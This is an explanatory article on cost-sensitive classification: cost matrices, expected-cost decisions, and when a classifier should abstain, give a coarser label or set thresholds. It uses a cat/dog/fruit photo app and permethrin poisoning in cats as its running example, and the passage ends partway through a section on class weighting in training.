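# Unequal costs of classification errors and the decision to answer or abstain

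## What does it mean for one classification error to cost more than another?

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a card payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate". A program that does this is called a classifier. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting the program to many labelled examples. Every classifier makes mistakes. Cost-sensitive classification is the study of what a classifier should do when some mistakes do more harm than others. It covers which label to choose and when to give no label or ask someone instead.

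### From a photograph to a label

Suppose an app sorts photographs into four classes: cat, dog, apple and orange. For each photograph, the classifier computes a score per class, and a last step usually turns the scores into four numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Ideally these numbers are posterior probabilities. The posterior probability of class j, written p_j, is the probability of that class given the input. (The prior probability is how common the class is, regardless of the particular input.) A blurred photograph of something small and furry might get p_cat = 0.2, p_dog = 0.8 and zero for both fruits.

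The app still has to pick a label in a separate step. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes most machine learning systems as having two stages, one that produces scores and one that makes the decision. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, illustrates the split with a weather example in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is one step, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is another. Two people who agree on the forecast can still decide differently if one of them will be wearing a suit and would mind getting wet more.

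The default answer is the class with the highest posterior, here "dog". If the posteriors are right, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average, so this rule is a good choice for anyone who wants few mistakes and considers them all equally bad.

### What accuracy assumes

Accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, also treats all errors alike, since each wrong answer lowers it by the same amount. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two classes, accuracy is a rescaled total of harm in which both kinds of error have equal weight. The paper gives the example of a theft of $250 worth of goods, which carries up to a year in jail. Picking the most accurate classifier for such cases means treating a wrongful year in jail as no worse than letting a shoplifter go, which few people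 believe.

Evaluating classifiers by accuracy is still widespread. Flores and colleagues had a language model search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for the measures that researchers used to evaluate two-class classifiers. Accuracy accounted for more than half of the measures used at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, the most common measure was one that scores how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

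### The cost matrix

The alternative is to write down what each mistake costs. A cost matrix is a table whose entry C(i, j) is the cost of answering i when the truth is j. For the photo app, with invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Answer | Truth: cat | Truth: dog | Truth: apple | Truth: orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **dog** | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **apple** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
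| **orange** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Correct answers cost 0, calling a cat a dog costs 10, and every other error costs 1. Changing the 10 to a 1 gives the cost table that accuracy implies. The table's rows are answers and its columns are true classes, as in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), though some authors, including Ferrer, swap the two.

There is a real reason for the 10. Suppose an owner uses the label to choose a flea treatment, and the product for dogs contains permethrin, an insecticide, as many do. According to the British Veterinary Medicines Directorate, in *Permethrin*, these products are safe for dogs if the owner follows the instructions, but high concentrations can be extremely poisonous to cats. Di Pietro, Falcone and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment of Permethrin Toxicosis in Cats by Intravenous Lipid Emulsion*, explain that cats are poor at glucuronidation,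 a chemical step in getting rid of permethrin, so its breakdown products can accumulate. They describe nine cats that arrived at a veterinary hospital with seizures after their owners had put a dog product on them. Seven belonged to one colony, whose owner had followed a seller's advice. All nine survived with treatment. The French health and safety agency ANSES, in *Do not treat your cat with antiparasitics for dogs*, recorded 143 cats with adverse reactions to permethrin products in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 58 were serious cases and five died.

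If the app instead mistakes a dog for a cat, the dog doesn't get the permethrin product and may keep its fleas a while longer. The veterinary reports support the view that mistaking a cat for a dog is worse, but they don't measure how much worse. Many cat owners would say it is far more than ten times worse.

The cost of an error also depends on how the label is used. Elkan describes predicting a class as acting as if that class were the true one. If the app only files holiday pictures into albums, a cat in the dog album is a nuisance, and the cost should be 1 instead of 10. Even within one use, assigning a single cost to each cell is a simplification. Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* gives the example of fraud detection, where the cost of missing a fraud depends on how much money it involved.

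### Two asymmetries

The table contains two kinds of inequality, which people often treat as one. First, the two directions of a single confusion can have different costs, as when C(dog, cat) is 10 and C(cat, dog) is 1. Second, costs can differ between pairs of classes. Mixing up cats and dogs can cost 10, while mixing up apples and oranges costs 1 in either direction. Either inequality can occur alone. If calling a dog a cat also cost 10, the directions would be equal but the pairs would still differ. With only two classes, there is only one pair, so only the directions can differ. Much of the literature is about this two-class case, where the errors are called "false positives" and "false negatives".

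In *Some Mistakes are More Mistaken Than Others*, a talk about classifying websites at the security company Sophos, Wild describes the costs of errors as "nonuniform and asymmetric". They are nonuniform because calling a pornographic site children's entertainment is much worse than calling a news site a business site. They are asymmetric because blocking a children's site as pornography is annoying but much less harmful than calling a pornographic site children's entertainment.

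Image recognition has mostly looked at pairs, and has used similarity to measure them. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, complain that standard measures treat all wrong classes as equally wrong. They define the severity of a mistake by how far up a tree of categories one must climb to find a group containing both the answer and the truth. By this measure, better image classifiers had made far fewer mistakes over the years, but the mistakes that remained were about as severe as before. The same complaint is still current. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, point out that if the photograph shows a warbler, right-or-wrong scoring gives the answers "thrush family" and "fungi" the same zero. Their graded score gives partial credit according to the depth of the closest shared ancestor in the tree of life:

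$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of shared ancestor}}{\text{depth of answer} + \text{depth of truth}}$$

This measure is better than right-or-wrong scoring for judging how much a model knows about biology, but it has two problems as a stand-in for cost. First, swapping the answer and the truth leaves the formula unchanged, so it can't assign different costs to calling a cat a dog and calling a dog a cat. Second, an error between close relatives in the tree is not necessarily less harmful. Mistaking a cat for a dog is dangerous partly because the two are close relatives, whereas an owner would notice at once if the app called the cat an apple.

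Bertinetto and colleagues' motivating example has the same problem. They write that a self-driving car makes a smaller error when it mistakes a lamppost for a tree than when it mistakes a person for a tree. That is true, but the lamppost error is the larger one when measured by distance in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind one of their two datasets. WordNet groups people and trees under organisms and puts lampposts under artefacts.

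### Expected cost

A system never knows the truth when it answers, so it cannot simply look up the cost of its mistake. It can compute an average. The expected cost of an answer is the cost under each possible truth, weighted by that truth's posterior probability:

$$\text{expected cost of answering } i = \sum_j p_j \, C(i, j)$$

For the blurred photograph, with p_cat = 0.2 and p_dog = 0.8:

- "dog" costs 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2
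- "cat" costs 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- "apple" and "orange" each cost 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1

The label "cat" has the lowest expected cost, although the animal is four times as likely to be a dog. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The label "cat" is a decision about flea treatment, and it looks odd only if one reads it as a statement of the system's belief. That belief is in the posteriors, which still favour "dog". However, an app that showed its user only the word "cat" would make this difference hard to see.

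Only the relative sizes of the costs matter for this choice. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes the unit but not which answer has the lowest cost. The unit need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

The zeros for correct answers deserve more suspicion. Elkan warns against the cost matrix supplied with the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants. It assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan calls this incoherent because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. Suppose the bank lends to one defaulter and one good borrower, and refuses one applicant of each kind. It loses 5 on the defaulter and earns 1 on the good borrower, a net loss of 4. Lending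 to four good borrowers would instead gain it 4, a difference of 8. The matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0 for these two cases, a difference of only 6.

The flaw does not change whom the bank refuses. Correcting it means subtracting 1 from both entries for good customers, which lowers the expected cost of lending and of refusing by the same amount. But the flaw does distort comparisons of total cost between groups with different proportions of good customers.

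### Same accuracy, different cost

Expected cost applies to a single input. To judge a whole classifier, one can add up the costs of the errors it actually made. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each label 400 photographs, 100 from each class, and each makes 20 mistakes:

| | Cats called dogs | Dogs called cats | Apples and oranges confused | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 1 | 10 | 95% | 101 |
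| **B** | 1 | 9 | 10 | 95% | 29 |

A's total cost is more than three times B's, even though their accuracy is the same. The more accurate classifier can even have the higher total cost. If B misclassified ten more dogs as cats, its accuracy would fall to 92.5%, below A's, and its total cost would rise to 39, still well below A's.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, give a case in which the less accurate classifier has the lower total cost. Out of 100 examples, 20 are positive. A missed positive costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. One classifier always answers "negative", so it is 80% accurate but misses all 20 positives, for a total cost of 180. The other misses 5 positives and raises 30 false alarms, which makes it 65% accurate, with a total cost of 75.

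Accuracy does not always mislead in practice, even when some errors are worse than others. The organisers of the ImageNet competition, for years the main contest in image recognition, at one time measured the severity of mistakes as well as plain error rates. Bertinetto and colleagues recount that the organisers dropped the severity measure because every measure ranked the entrants in the same order. But that measure defined severity as distance in a category tree, and ranking by a cost matrix with one very large entry may well give a different order.

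### Cost, probability and rarity

Lombardo and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to blame the failure in their example on class imbalance, the fact that one class is rarer than the other, and the arithmetic supports them. If there are still 20 positives and 80 negatives but both errors cost 1, the classifier that always answers "negative" costs 20 and its rival costs 35, so ignoring the rare class is the better policy. Accuracy also fails in the photo example, where the classes are perfectly balanced.

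Practitioners often respond to imbalance with balanced accuracy, which computes the accuracy within each class and averages the results. Ferrer shows that this is also a choice of costs, in which the cost of an error on a class is inversely proportional to the class's frequency. Suppose 1% of an app's animal photographs show cats and 99% show dogs. Balanced accuracy then makes a missed cat 99 times as costly as a missed dog. In a cat-lovers' app with the proportions reversed, it makes a missed dog 99 times as costly, even though permethrin is still poisonous to the cat and not to the dog. Balancing may help when the rare class happens to be the costly one to miss, as is often the case with serious diseases.

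Rarity should affect a decision through the probabilities. A posterior already reflects how common each class is, so the cost matrix should hold only the consequences of a mistake. How often a mistake happens is separate from how bad it is. In 2013, by the Veterinary Medicines Directorate's figures, British owners and vets reported one affected cat for every 135,000 doses of permethrin product sold for dogs. That is rare, even allowing for unreported accidents, but the harm to an affected cat is no less severe. Expected cost is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, so an error ten times as costly as another and a tenth as likely contributes the same amount.

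Ferrer (2025) finds in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* that machine learning researchers rarely use expected cost in its general form, though textbooks routinely introduce it. The main exception she knows of is speech processing, where expected cost is a standard measure of how well systems recognise speakers and languages.

### Giving no label, and asking

So far the app has had to choose one of four labels, but the definition of expected cost doesn't require that. Ferrer gives a medical example in which the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour" and the possible decisions are to operate, send the patient home, or do more tests. The rows of a cost matrix are actions, and there can be more actions than classes.

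Turney adds a row for the answer "unknown". Giving no label is called abstaining, or the reject option in the older literature. In the photo app, abstaining costs 0.3 whatever the truth is, because the owner then has to identify the animal without help. The fifth row of the table is therefore 0.3 in every column, and the expected cost of abstaining is also 0.3. For the blurred animal, this is lower than the expected cost of answering "cat" (0.8) or "dog" (2), so the app should abstain. Suppose the app is exactly as unsure about a blurred fruit, with a posterior of 0.8 for apple and 0.2 for orange. Because the costs of errors are different for fruit, answering "apple" has an expected cost of 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the app should answer.

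Another possible action is to ask someone else. Turney's learner can pay a teacher to classify a case, and a rational learner compares that price with the expected cost of classifying the case itself. Unlike abstaining, asking produces a label. If the person who answers is sometimes wrong, the expected cost of asking is the price of the question plus the expected cost of that person's mistakes. The same matrix gives the costs of those mistakes, so a vet's receptionist who takes a cat for a dog also makes an error that costs 10.

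## When is abstaining cheaper than answering?

The photo app gave the blurred animal no label because every label had an expected cost above 0.3, the cost of abstaining. The same comparison works for any number of classes and any cost matrix:

1. For each label i, compute the expected cost, Σ p_j C(i, j).
2. Find the label with the smallest expected cost.
3. Give that label if its expected cost is below r. Otherwise abstain.

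If the posteriors are right, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each photograph gives the lowest average cost of any rule, because the app's action on one photograph doesn't change the cost of any other. When the best label has an expected cost of exactly r, the cost of abstaining, answering and abstaining are equally good.

The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) gave each possible decision a weight for its consequences and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. Most later authors cite a second paper by Chow, from 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the 1970 paper treats all errors as equally costly. Their own statement of the rule allows arbitrary costs.

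### Chow's rule

If every error costs 1, the expected cost of label i is just the probability that the truth is something else, 1 − p_i. The cheapest label is then the most probable one, and the general rule shrinks to a test of confidence:

$$\text{answer if } \max_j p_j \ge 1 - r, \text{ otherwise abstain}$$

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, every error costs 1, and abstaining costs r. Under Chow's rule, the system answers when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − r, and otherwise abstains. With r = 0.3, it answers when it is at least 70% sure. A lower r means more abstentions and fewer errors. If every error costs c instead of 1, r/c replaces r in the rule.

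Under Chow's rule, a system with K classes should always answer if abstaining costs more than 1 − 1/K. The posteriors of the K classes sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the best label has an expected cost of at most 1 − 1/K. For two classes the limit is 1/2, which Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, explain by noting that choosing a label with a fair coin toss, without looking at the input, has an average cost of 1/2.

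With four classes and equal error costs, the expected cost of the best label is at most 3/4, and it reaches that limit only when all four classes are equally likely. If the photograph clearly shows a fruit, only apple and orange remain, and the limit falls to 1/2. If abstaining costs r = 0.6, the app might therefore abstain on a photograph too blurred to rule out any class, but never on one that clearly shows a fruit.

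### Two classes with unequal costs

Now let one class cost a when the system misnames it and the other cost b. For cats and dogs, a = 10 is the cost of calling a cat a dog and b = 1 is the cost of calling a dog a cat. Write p for the probability of the class whose misnaming costs a, here the cat. Then:

- "dog" has an expected cost of a × p, which is below r when p < r/a
- "cat" has an expected cost of b × (1 − p), which is below r when p > 1 − r/b

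Between these two thresholds both labels cost more than r, so the system should abstain:

$$\frac{r}{a} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{b}$$

The range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end. Rearranging r/a < 1 − r/b gives the condition

$$r < \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the best label in the hardest possible case. As p rises from 0, the expected cost of "dog" rises and that of "cat" falls, until both equal ab/(a + b) at p = b/(a + b). At any other p, one of the two labels has an expected cost below this. Yuan and Wegkamp state the same condition with the larger cost set to 1. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two costs, but it is half the harmonic mean.

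For apples and oranges, the limit on the cost of abstaining is 1/2, as under Chow's rule. For cats and dogs, it is 10/11 (about 0.91). Making the worse error far more costly raises the limit only slightly, to 0.999 when a = 1,000. The limit can never reach 1, because the app could call every animal a cat at a cost of at most 1 per animal. When one label is fairly safe, a high cost for the other error makes the safe label attractive, and abstaining must still cost less than choosing that label.

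With r = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3/10 = 0.03 for cats and 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7 for dogs. If the app must always answer, a single threshold of 1/11, about 0.09, separates "dog" from "cat".

| Probability of cat | If the app must answer | If it may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.03 | "dog" | "dog" |
| 0.03 to 0.09 | "dog" | abstain |
| 0.09 to 0.7 | "cat" | abstain |
| above 0.7 | "cat" | "cat" |

The blurred animal has a 20% chance of being a cat, which puts it in the third row. For fruit, both kinds of error cost 1, so the app abstains only when the probability of an orange is between 30% and 70%. The equally blurred apple has a 20% chance of being an orange, so the app labels it an apple.

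Abstaining need not cost the same for every class. Some owners who get no label might buy the dog product anyway, which would make silence more harmful when the animal is a cat. Pietraszek allows for this with a separate abstention cost for each true class. If abstaining costs r_a on one class and r_b on the other, it is worth considering only when

$$\frac{r_a}{a} + \frac{r_b}{b} < 1$$

Suppose abstaining costs 3 on a cat and still 0.3 on a dog. The sum is 0.6, so abstaining is still useful for some photographs, but only when the probability of cat is between about 0.04 and 0.19. The blurred animal, at 0.2, is now just outside that range. Abstaining would cost 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.84, slightly more than the 0.8 for answering "cat".

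### Why one confidence threshold fails

Many systems follow Chow's rule and abstain whenever their highest posterior is below a fixed value. This is right when all errors cost the same, but the photo app's errors have different costs, so it needs different thresholds. If abstaining again costs 0.3 in every case, the app should require 97% confidence to answer "dog" when the alternative is a cat, and 70% to answer "cat", "apple" or "orange".

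No single confidence threshold works for both kinds of error. With a threshold of 70%, the app labels the blurred animal a dog, at an expected cost of 2, when abstaining would cost 0.3. With a threshold of 97%, it avoids that mistake but abstains on an animal that is 90% likely to be a cat, at a cost of 0.3, when answering would have an expected cost of 0.1. It also abstains on most of the slightly doubtful fruit.

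A natural fix is to give each label its own threshold. Zhang and Hu (2013) use a rule of this kind in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, where label i requires a posterior of at least 1 − T_i. They show that the system can abstain only if the T_i sum to less than K − 1. Both limits above follow from this condition. With equal costs, every T_i is r, so Kr must be below K − 1, which gives r < 1 − 1/K. With two classes, the T_i are r/a and r/b, and their sum must be below 1, which gives r < ab/(a + b).

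But separate thresholds minimize expected cost only if the cost of a wrong label doesn't depend on the true class, which is often not the case with more than two classes. Suppose two photographs are each 90% likely to show a dog. If the other 10% is apple, answering "dog" has an expected cost of 0.1, and the app should answer. If the other 10% is cat, the expected cost is 1, and the app should abstain. Any threshold on the probability of "dog" would give the same decision for both photographs, so the app has to compute the expected cost from the posterior probabilities of all the classes.

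*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that separate thresholds can also improve on Chow's rule when the posteriors are wrong, even if all errors cost the same.

### A coarser answer

Abstaining discards information the system has. For example, it may be unable to distinguish a cat from a dog in a blurred photograph but still identify the subject as an animal with certainty. The cost matrix can include another row for the answer "an animal".

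Suppose the answer "an animal" costs 0.2 if the photograph shows a cat or a dog, since it is correct but vague, and 1 if it shows a fruit. For the blurred animal, its expected cost is 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 cost of abstaining. For a photograph at 50% dog, 20% cat and 30% apple, its expected cost is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, so abstaining is better. Setting the cost at 0.2 assumes that the vague answer has some use, such as putting the photograph in a folder of pets. An owner choosing a flea treatment already knows that the pet is an animal, so for that purpose "an animal" should cost the same as abstaining.

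*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) presents an image classifier that can vary how specific its answers are. It uses a WordNet hierarchy with specific classes at the bottom, broader groups above them and "entity" at the top. An answer counts as correct if it is the true class or any group that contains it. "Entity" is therefore always correct but never informative, so a system optimized only for accuracy could give that answer every time.

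To prevent this, the method rewards detail. A correct answer earns its information gain, which is the number of bits by which it narrows down the classes:

$$\text{reward} = \log_2(\text{number of classes}) - \log_2(\text{number of classes the answer covers})$$

In the photo app, a correct "dog" would score 2 bits, a correct "animal" 1 bit and "thing" 0. A wrong answer also scores 0. The aim is to score as high as possible while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, such as 90%.

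The DARTS algorithm adds the same number λ to the reward of every answer, then picks the answer with the highest (reward + λ) × probability of being correct. For the blurred animal with λ = 0, "dog" scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and "animal" scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the answer is "dog". With λ = 4, the scores are 4.8 and 5, so the answer is "animal". Raising λ favors answers that are more likely to be correct, even if their reward is lower. DARTS searches for the λ at which accuracy on held-out images just reaches the target. The classifier doesn't need retraining, because λ only affects how the answer is chosen.

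This λ acts as a cost for errors. Choosing the highest score is the same as minimising expected cost when a correct "dog" costs 0, a correct "animal" 1, "thing" 2 and any wrong answer 2 + λ. Deng and colleagues allow rewards other than information gain, but a reward depends only on the answer, so calling a cat a dog still costs as much as calling it an orange. An app that has to avoid one particular confusion therefore still needs the full cost matrix.

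They tested DARTS on three sets of images. On 1,000 classes, an ordinary classifier that always named a specific class was correct 41.5% of the time. With no binding accuracy target, DARTS was correct 70.5% of the time and also conveyed slightly more correct information, 0.423 against 0.415 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. So some vague answers were better than the guesses they replaced even before anyone asked for caution. With a target of 90%, the answers split as follows:

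| Dataset | Specific class | Broader group | "Entity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Over 10,000 classes and groups | 19% | 64% | 17% |

On the smallest set, with 65 classes, the ordinary classifier was 39.1% accurate. At 90% accuracy, DARTS named the specific class 27% of the time and one of five basic groups, such as "dog" or "cat", another 49% of the time. On average, its answers were as informative as always correctly naming a group of about 15 classes.

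At the same accuracy, DARTS conveyed much more correct information on all three sets than ordinary abstention, a rule that names a specific class when its confidence is high enough and otherwise outputs "entity". Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2012, so a current one would need vague answers less often, but those answers would still have an advantage over silence on doubtful images. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) trains a separate network to choose the level of specificity, and reports better results than earlier methods on large collections of images and videos.

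### A budget instead of a price

Deng and colleagues fix a target accuracy and derive the cost of an error from it. Designers can likewise fix an abstention rate and derive the cost of abstaining from it. Franc and colleagues note that r is hard to state when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as harm to a patient and an hour of a doctor's time. Sometimes the constraint is the number of cases someone can handle, as in Pietraszek's example of a person who takes whatever the classifier leaves unlabelled. If 1,000 cases arrive per hour and that person can handle 50, the classifier may abstain on at most 5%, whatever an abstention costs.

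There are three ways to set up the problem. The designer can fix the abstention cost r, as in the rest of this section. Under a *bounded-abstention* rule, the designer fixes the coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and minimizes the average cost on those inputs. Under a *bounded-improvement* rule, the designer caps the average cost on the answered inputs and maximizes coverage.

Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. For each input, find the label with the smallest expected cost, then answer if that cost is below some threshold. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. Take ten photographs whose best labels have expected costs of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

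| What the designer fixes | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Abstaining costs 0.3 | Answers the seven photographs with costs below 0.3 |
| Coverage of at least 70% | Answers the seven photographs with the lowest costs |
| Average cost of at most 0.1 on answered photographs | Goes up the list until the average reaches 0.1, after seven photographs |

The third row caps an average and gives no guarantee about any single photograph. The seventh photograph has an expected cost of 0.25, well above the cap, but still gets an answer because the easy photographs before it keep the average within the cap.

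An abstention cost and an abstention budget are equivalent only for a fixed set of cases. Suppose the next ten photographs are all sharp, and the best label for each has an expected cost of at most 0.05. An app with an abstention cost of 0.3 answers all ten. An app with a 70% coverage target still abstains on the three least certain, because abstaining within its budget adds no cost and lowers the average cost of its answers. If the next ten are all very blurry, the second app still has to answer seven. A budget therefore acts like an abstention cost that changes with the difficulty of the cases. This is reasonable when the limit is how many abstentions a person has time to review, but it is a poor way to express how bad an error is.

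Budgets also create a problem with ties. Suppose five of ten photographs have an expected cost of 0.1, the other five have an expected cost of 0.4, and coverage must be 70%. The app has to answer two of the five harder ones, but no threshold can separate them. The optimal strategy is to answer each of the harder five with probability 0.4. With a fixed cost of abstaining, ties at the threshold don't matter because answering and abstaining have the same expected cost. In practice, expected costs usually vary continuously, so exact ties are too rare to require randomizing.

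Chow's 1957 paper considered both a known cost of abstaining, r, and a fixed budget, where the aim is the lowest error rate for a given rate of abstention. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) credits Chow with the optimal rule for both versions, and extends the budgeted rule for two classes and equal costs to cases with ties. As Shekhar and colleagues point out, a designer who knows r knows the threshold in advance, whereas one with a budget has to estimate it from data. These data need no labels, because the designer only has to estimate how many inputs fall in the doubtful range. To guarantee that the budget holds, their proof uses a safety margin, which by their formula is about 28 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs and about 3 with a million.

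A system with a limited abstention budget should abstain first on the inputs with the highest expected cost. When errors have unequal costs, these are not always the inputs with the lowest confidence. The classifier is 80% confident about both the blurred apple and the blurred dog, but their best labels have expected costs of 0.2 and 0.8, so the system should abstain on the dog first. Franc and colleagues show that any score that ranks inputs by expected cost is enough for the best strategy, even if its values have no meaning beyond the ranking. One way to get such a score is to train a second model to predict the classifier's cost on each input. The designer can then adjust to a new cost of abstaining or a new budget by moving a threshold, without retraining.

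A risk-coverage curve plots the average cost of the answered inputs against coverage. For the ten photographs above, the average is 0.25 at full coverage, about 0.14 at 80% and 0.1 at 70%. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025), which uses prostate cancer diagnosis as a case study, proposes the area under such a curve as an overall measure for comparing classifiers. The area is convenient because it doesn't require choosing r. However, Franc and colleagues show that it estimates the average cost for a coverage target chosen at random, with every level equally likely. It therefore includes coverage levels below 50%, which matter little to a hospital that would never leave half its patients undiagnosed.

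### Thresholds from a ROC curve

With two classes, a designer can find both thresholds from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, without posteriors. Suppose the app gives each animal a score that tends to be higher for cats. For every cut-off, the curve plots the share of cats scoring above it against the share of dogs scoring above it. A lower cut-off is a point further along the curve, where the app correctly includes more cats but also wrongly includes more dogs.

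The slope of the curve shows how quickly the share of cats above the cut-off grows, compared with the share of dogs, as the cut-off falls. If there are equally many of both, the slope at a cut-off equals the odds that an animal with that score is a cat. The thresholds of 0.03 and 0.7 therefore become slopes of 0.03/0.97 ≈ 0.031 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. If there are ten times as many dogs, both slopes are ten times as high. The designer finds the points on the curve with these slopes and reads off their cut-offs. The app labels animals above the higher cut-off "cat" and those below the lower one "dog", and abstains on the rest.

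*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) introduced this method, and *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connected it with a general form of Chow's rule. In practice, the ROC curve comes from a limited number of examples and has dents, which Tortorella first bridges with straight lines.

Tortorella tested the rule on medical data from 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, using seven invented sets of costs. Abstaining always cost 12.5, while correct diagnoses earned a benefit. In four of the seven sets, abstaining was never worthwhile. In one of these four, missing a case of diabetes cost 50 and correctly diagnosing one earned 50. Compared with a correct diagnosis, abstaining on a diabetic patient therefore lost 62.5, and a wrong diagnosis lost 100. Abstaining compared even less favorably for healthy patients.

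For the other three sets, Tortorella reports that abstaining raised the average benefit from 9.2 to 16.1, from −7.2 to −4.0 and from −40.0 to −26.1. The two figures in each pair are on different scales, because those without abstention are weighted by how common each class is, while those with abstention are the sum of the two class averages. Applying the weights to the paper's rates gives 5.0, −3.9 and −10.7 with abstention. On this scale, abstaining shows no gain for the mildest costs and a larger gain than reported for the harshest. The test set had fewer than 154 women, so none of these numbers is precise.

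Pietraszek's experiments are broader, covering 15 standard datasets with three ratios between the two error costs and four abstention costs, for 180 combinations. In 152 of them, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower total cost, including the cost of abstentions, than the best classifier that always answered. When abstentions were limited in number instead of each having a cost, it did better in 179 of 180. This second result is less impressive because the average cost was calculated only over the answered cases, and leaving out the hardest cases should nearly always lower that average.

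The abstention budgets also worked reasonably well on new data. The share of abstentions differed from the intended share by about 8% of its value on average. Caps on cost were less reliable. The improvement was on average 31% larger than requested, with wide variation between runs.

The ROC method has the advantage of using only the order of the scores. A classifier that is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% can still have a good curve, and the cut-offs will be in the right places as long as the data behind the curve resemble future cases. However, the method works only for two classes. It could set the thresholds between cats and dogs or between apples and oranges, but an app that sorts all four needs the posterior probabilities.

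## How are unequal costs written into training?

The rules for answering and abstaining all start from a finished classifier, but costs can also enter while the classifier is learning. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier step by step to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. Most algorithms can't use the total cost of the classifier's errors as the loss, because a small adjustment usually changes no label. The total cost then stays the same, so the algorithm can't tell which adjustment would help. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, which can include none, part or all of the cost matrix.

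### Leaving the costs until later

The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, has no term for the costs of different errors. For each training photograph, it equals −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the true class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's outputs match the true probabilities. For example, if 20% of photographs like the one of the blurred animal show cats, a classifier's average loss on them is 0.50 if it outputs 0.2 for "cat", 0.64 if it outputs 0.05, and 0.69 if it outputs 0.5.

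The app can then use the outputs to compute the expected cost of each action and choose the action with the lowest. Elkan recommends this method for the learners he studied. The method works with any cost matrix, including one with rows for abstaining and for vague answers, and the costs can be changed without retraining.

The costs can even differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank can use the same classifier for a $10 payment and a $1,000 payment, but it should refuse the first only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, and the second if it is above about 4%.

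The method depends on accurate probabilities, but training also refines probabilities that don't affect the decision. If abstaining costs 0.3, the app labels a fruit "apple" whether the probability is 0.8 or 0.95, yet cross-entropy still trains the classifier to distinguish these two cases. A small model may learn this distinction and estimate probabilities near the threshold less accurately as a result, which is the main argument for putting the costs into training.

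### Weighting the classes

The oldest way to do that is to make some training examples count for more. Take cats and dogs, and suppose that the app must answer. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, write Elkan's threshold for two classes in a form that gives, for the cat:

$$p^* = \frac{C(\text{cat},\text{dog})}{C(\text{cat},\text{dog}) + C(\text{dog},\text{cat})} = \frac{1}{1+10} = \frac{1}{11}$$

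The app should answer "cat" whenever the probability of a cat is above 1/11. An ordinary classifier switches at 1/2. Elkan's theorem shows how to change the training set so that a classifier with threshold p₀ behaves as if its threshold were p*. The developer multiplies the number of examples of the other class, here the dogs, by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With p* = 1/11 and p₀ = 1/2, this comes to 1/10. The developer can keep a tenth of the dog photographs, or keep them all and give each cat photograph ten times the weight in the loss. Suppose 1,100 training photographs look exactly alike and 100 of them show cats, so the true probability of a cat is 1/11. With tenfold weights, the cats count as 1,000 against 1,000 dogs, so the classifier outputs 1/2, the threshold at which it switches labels.

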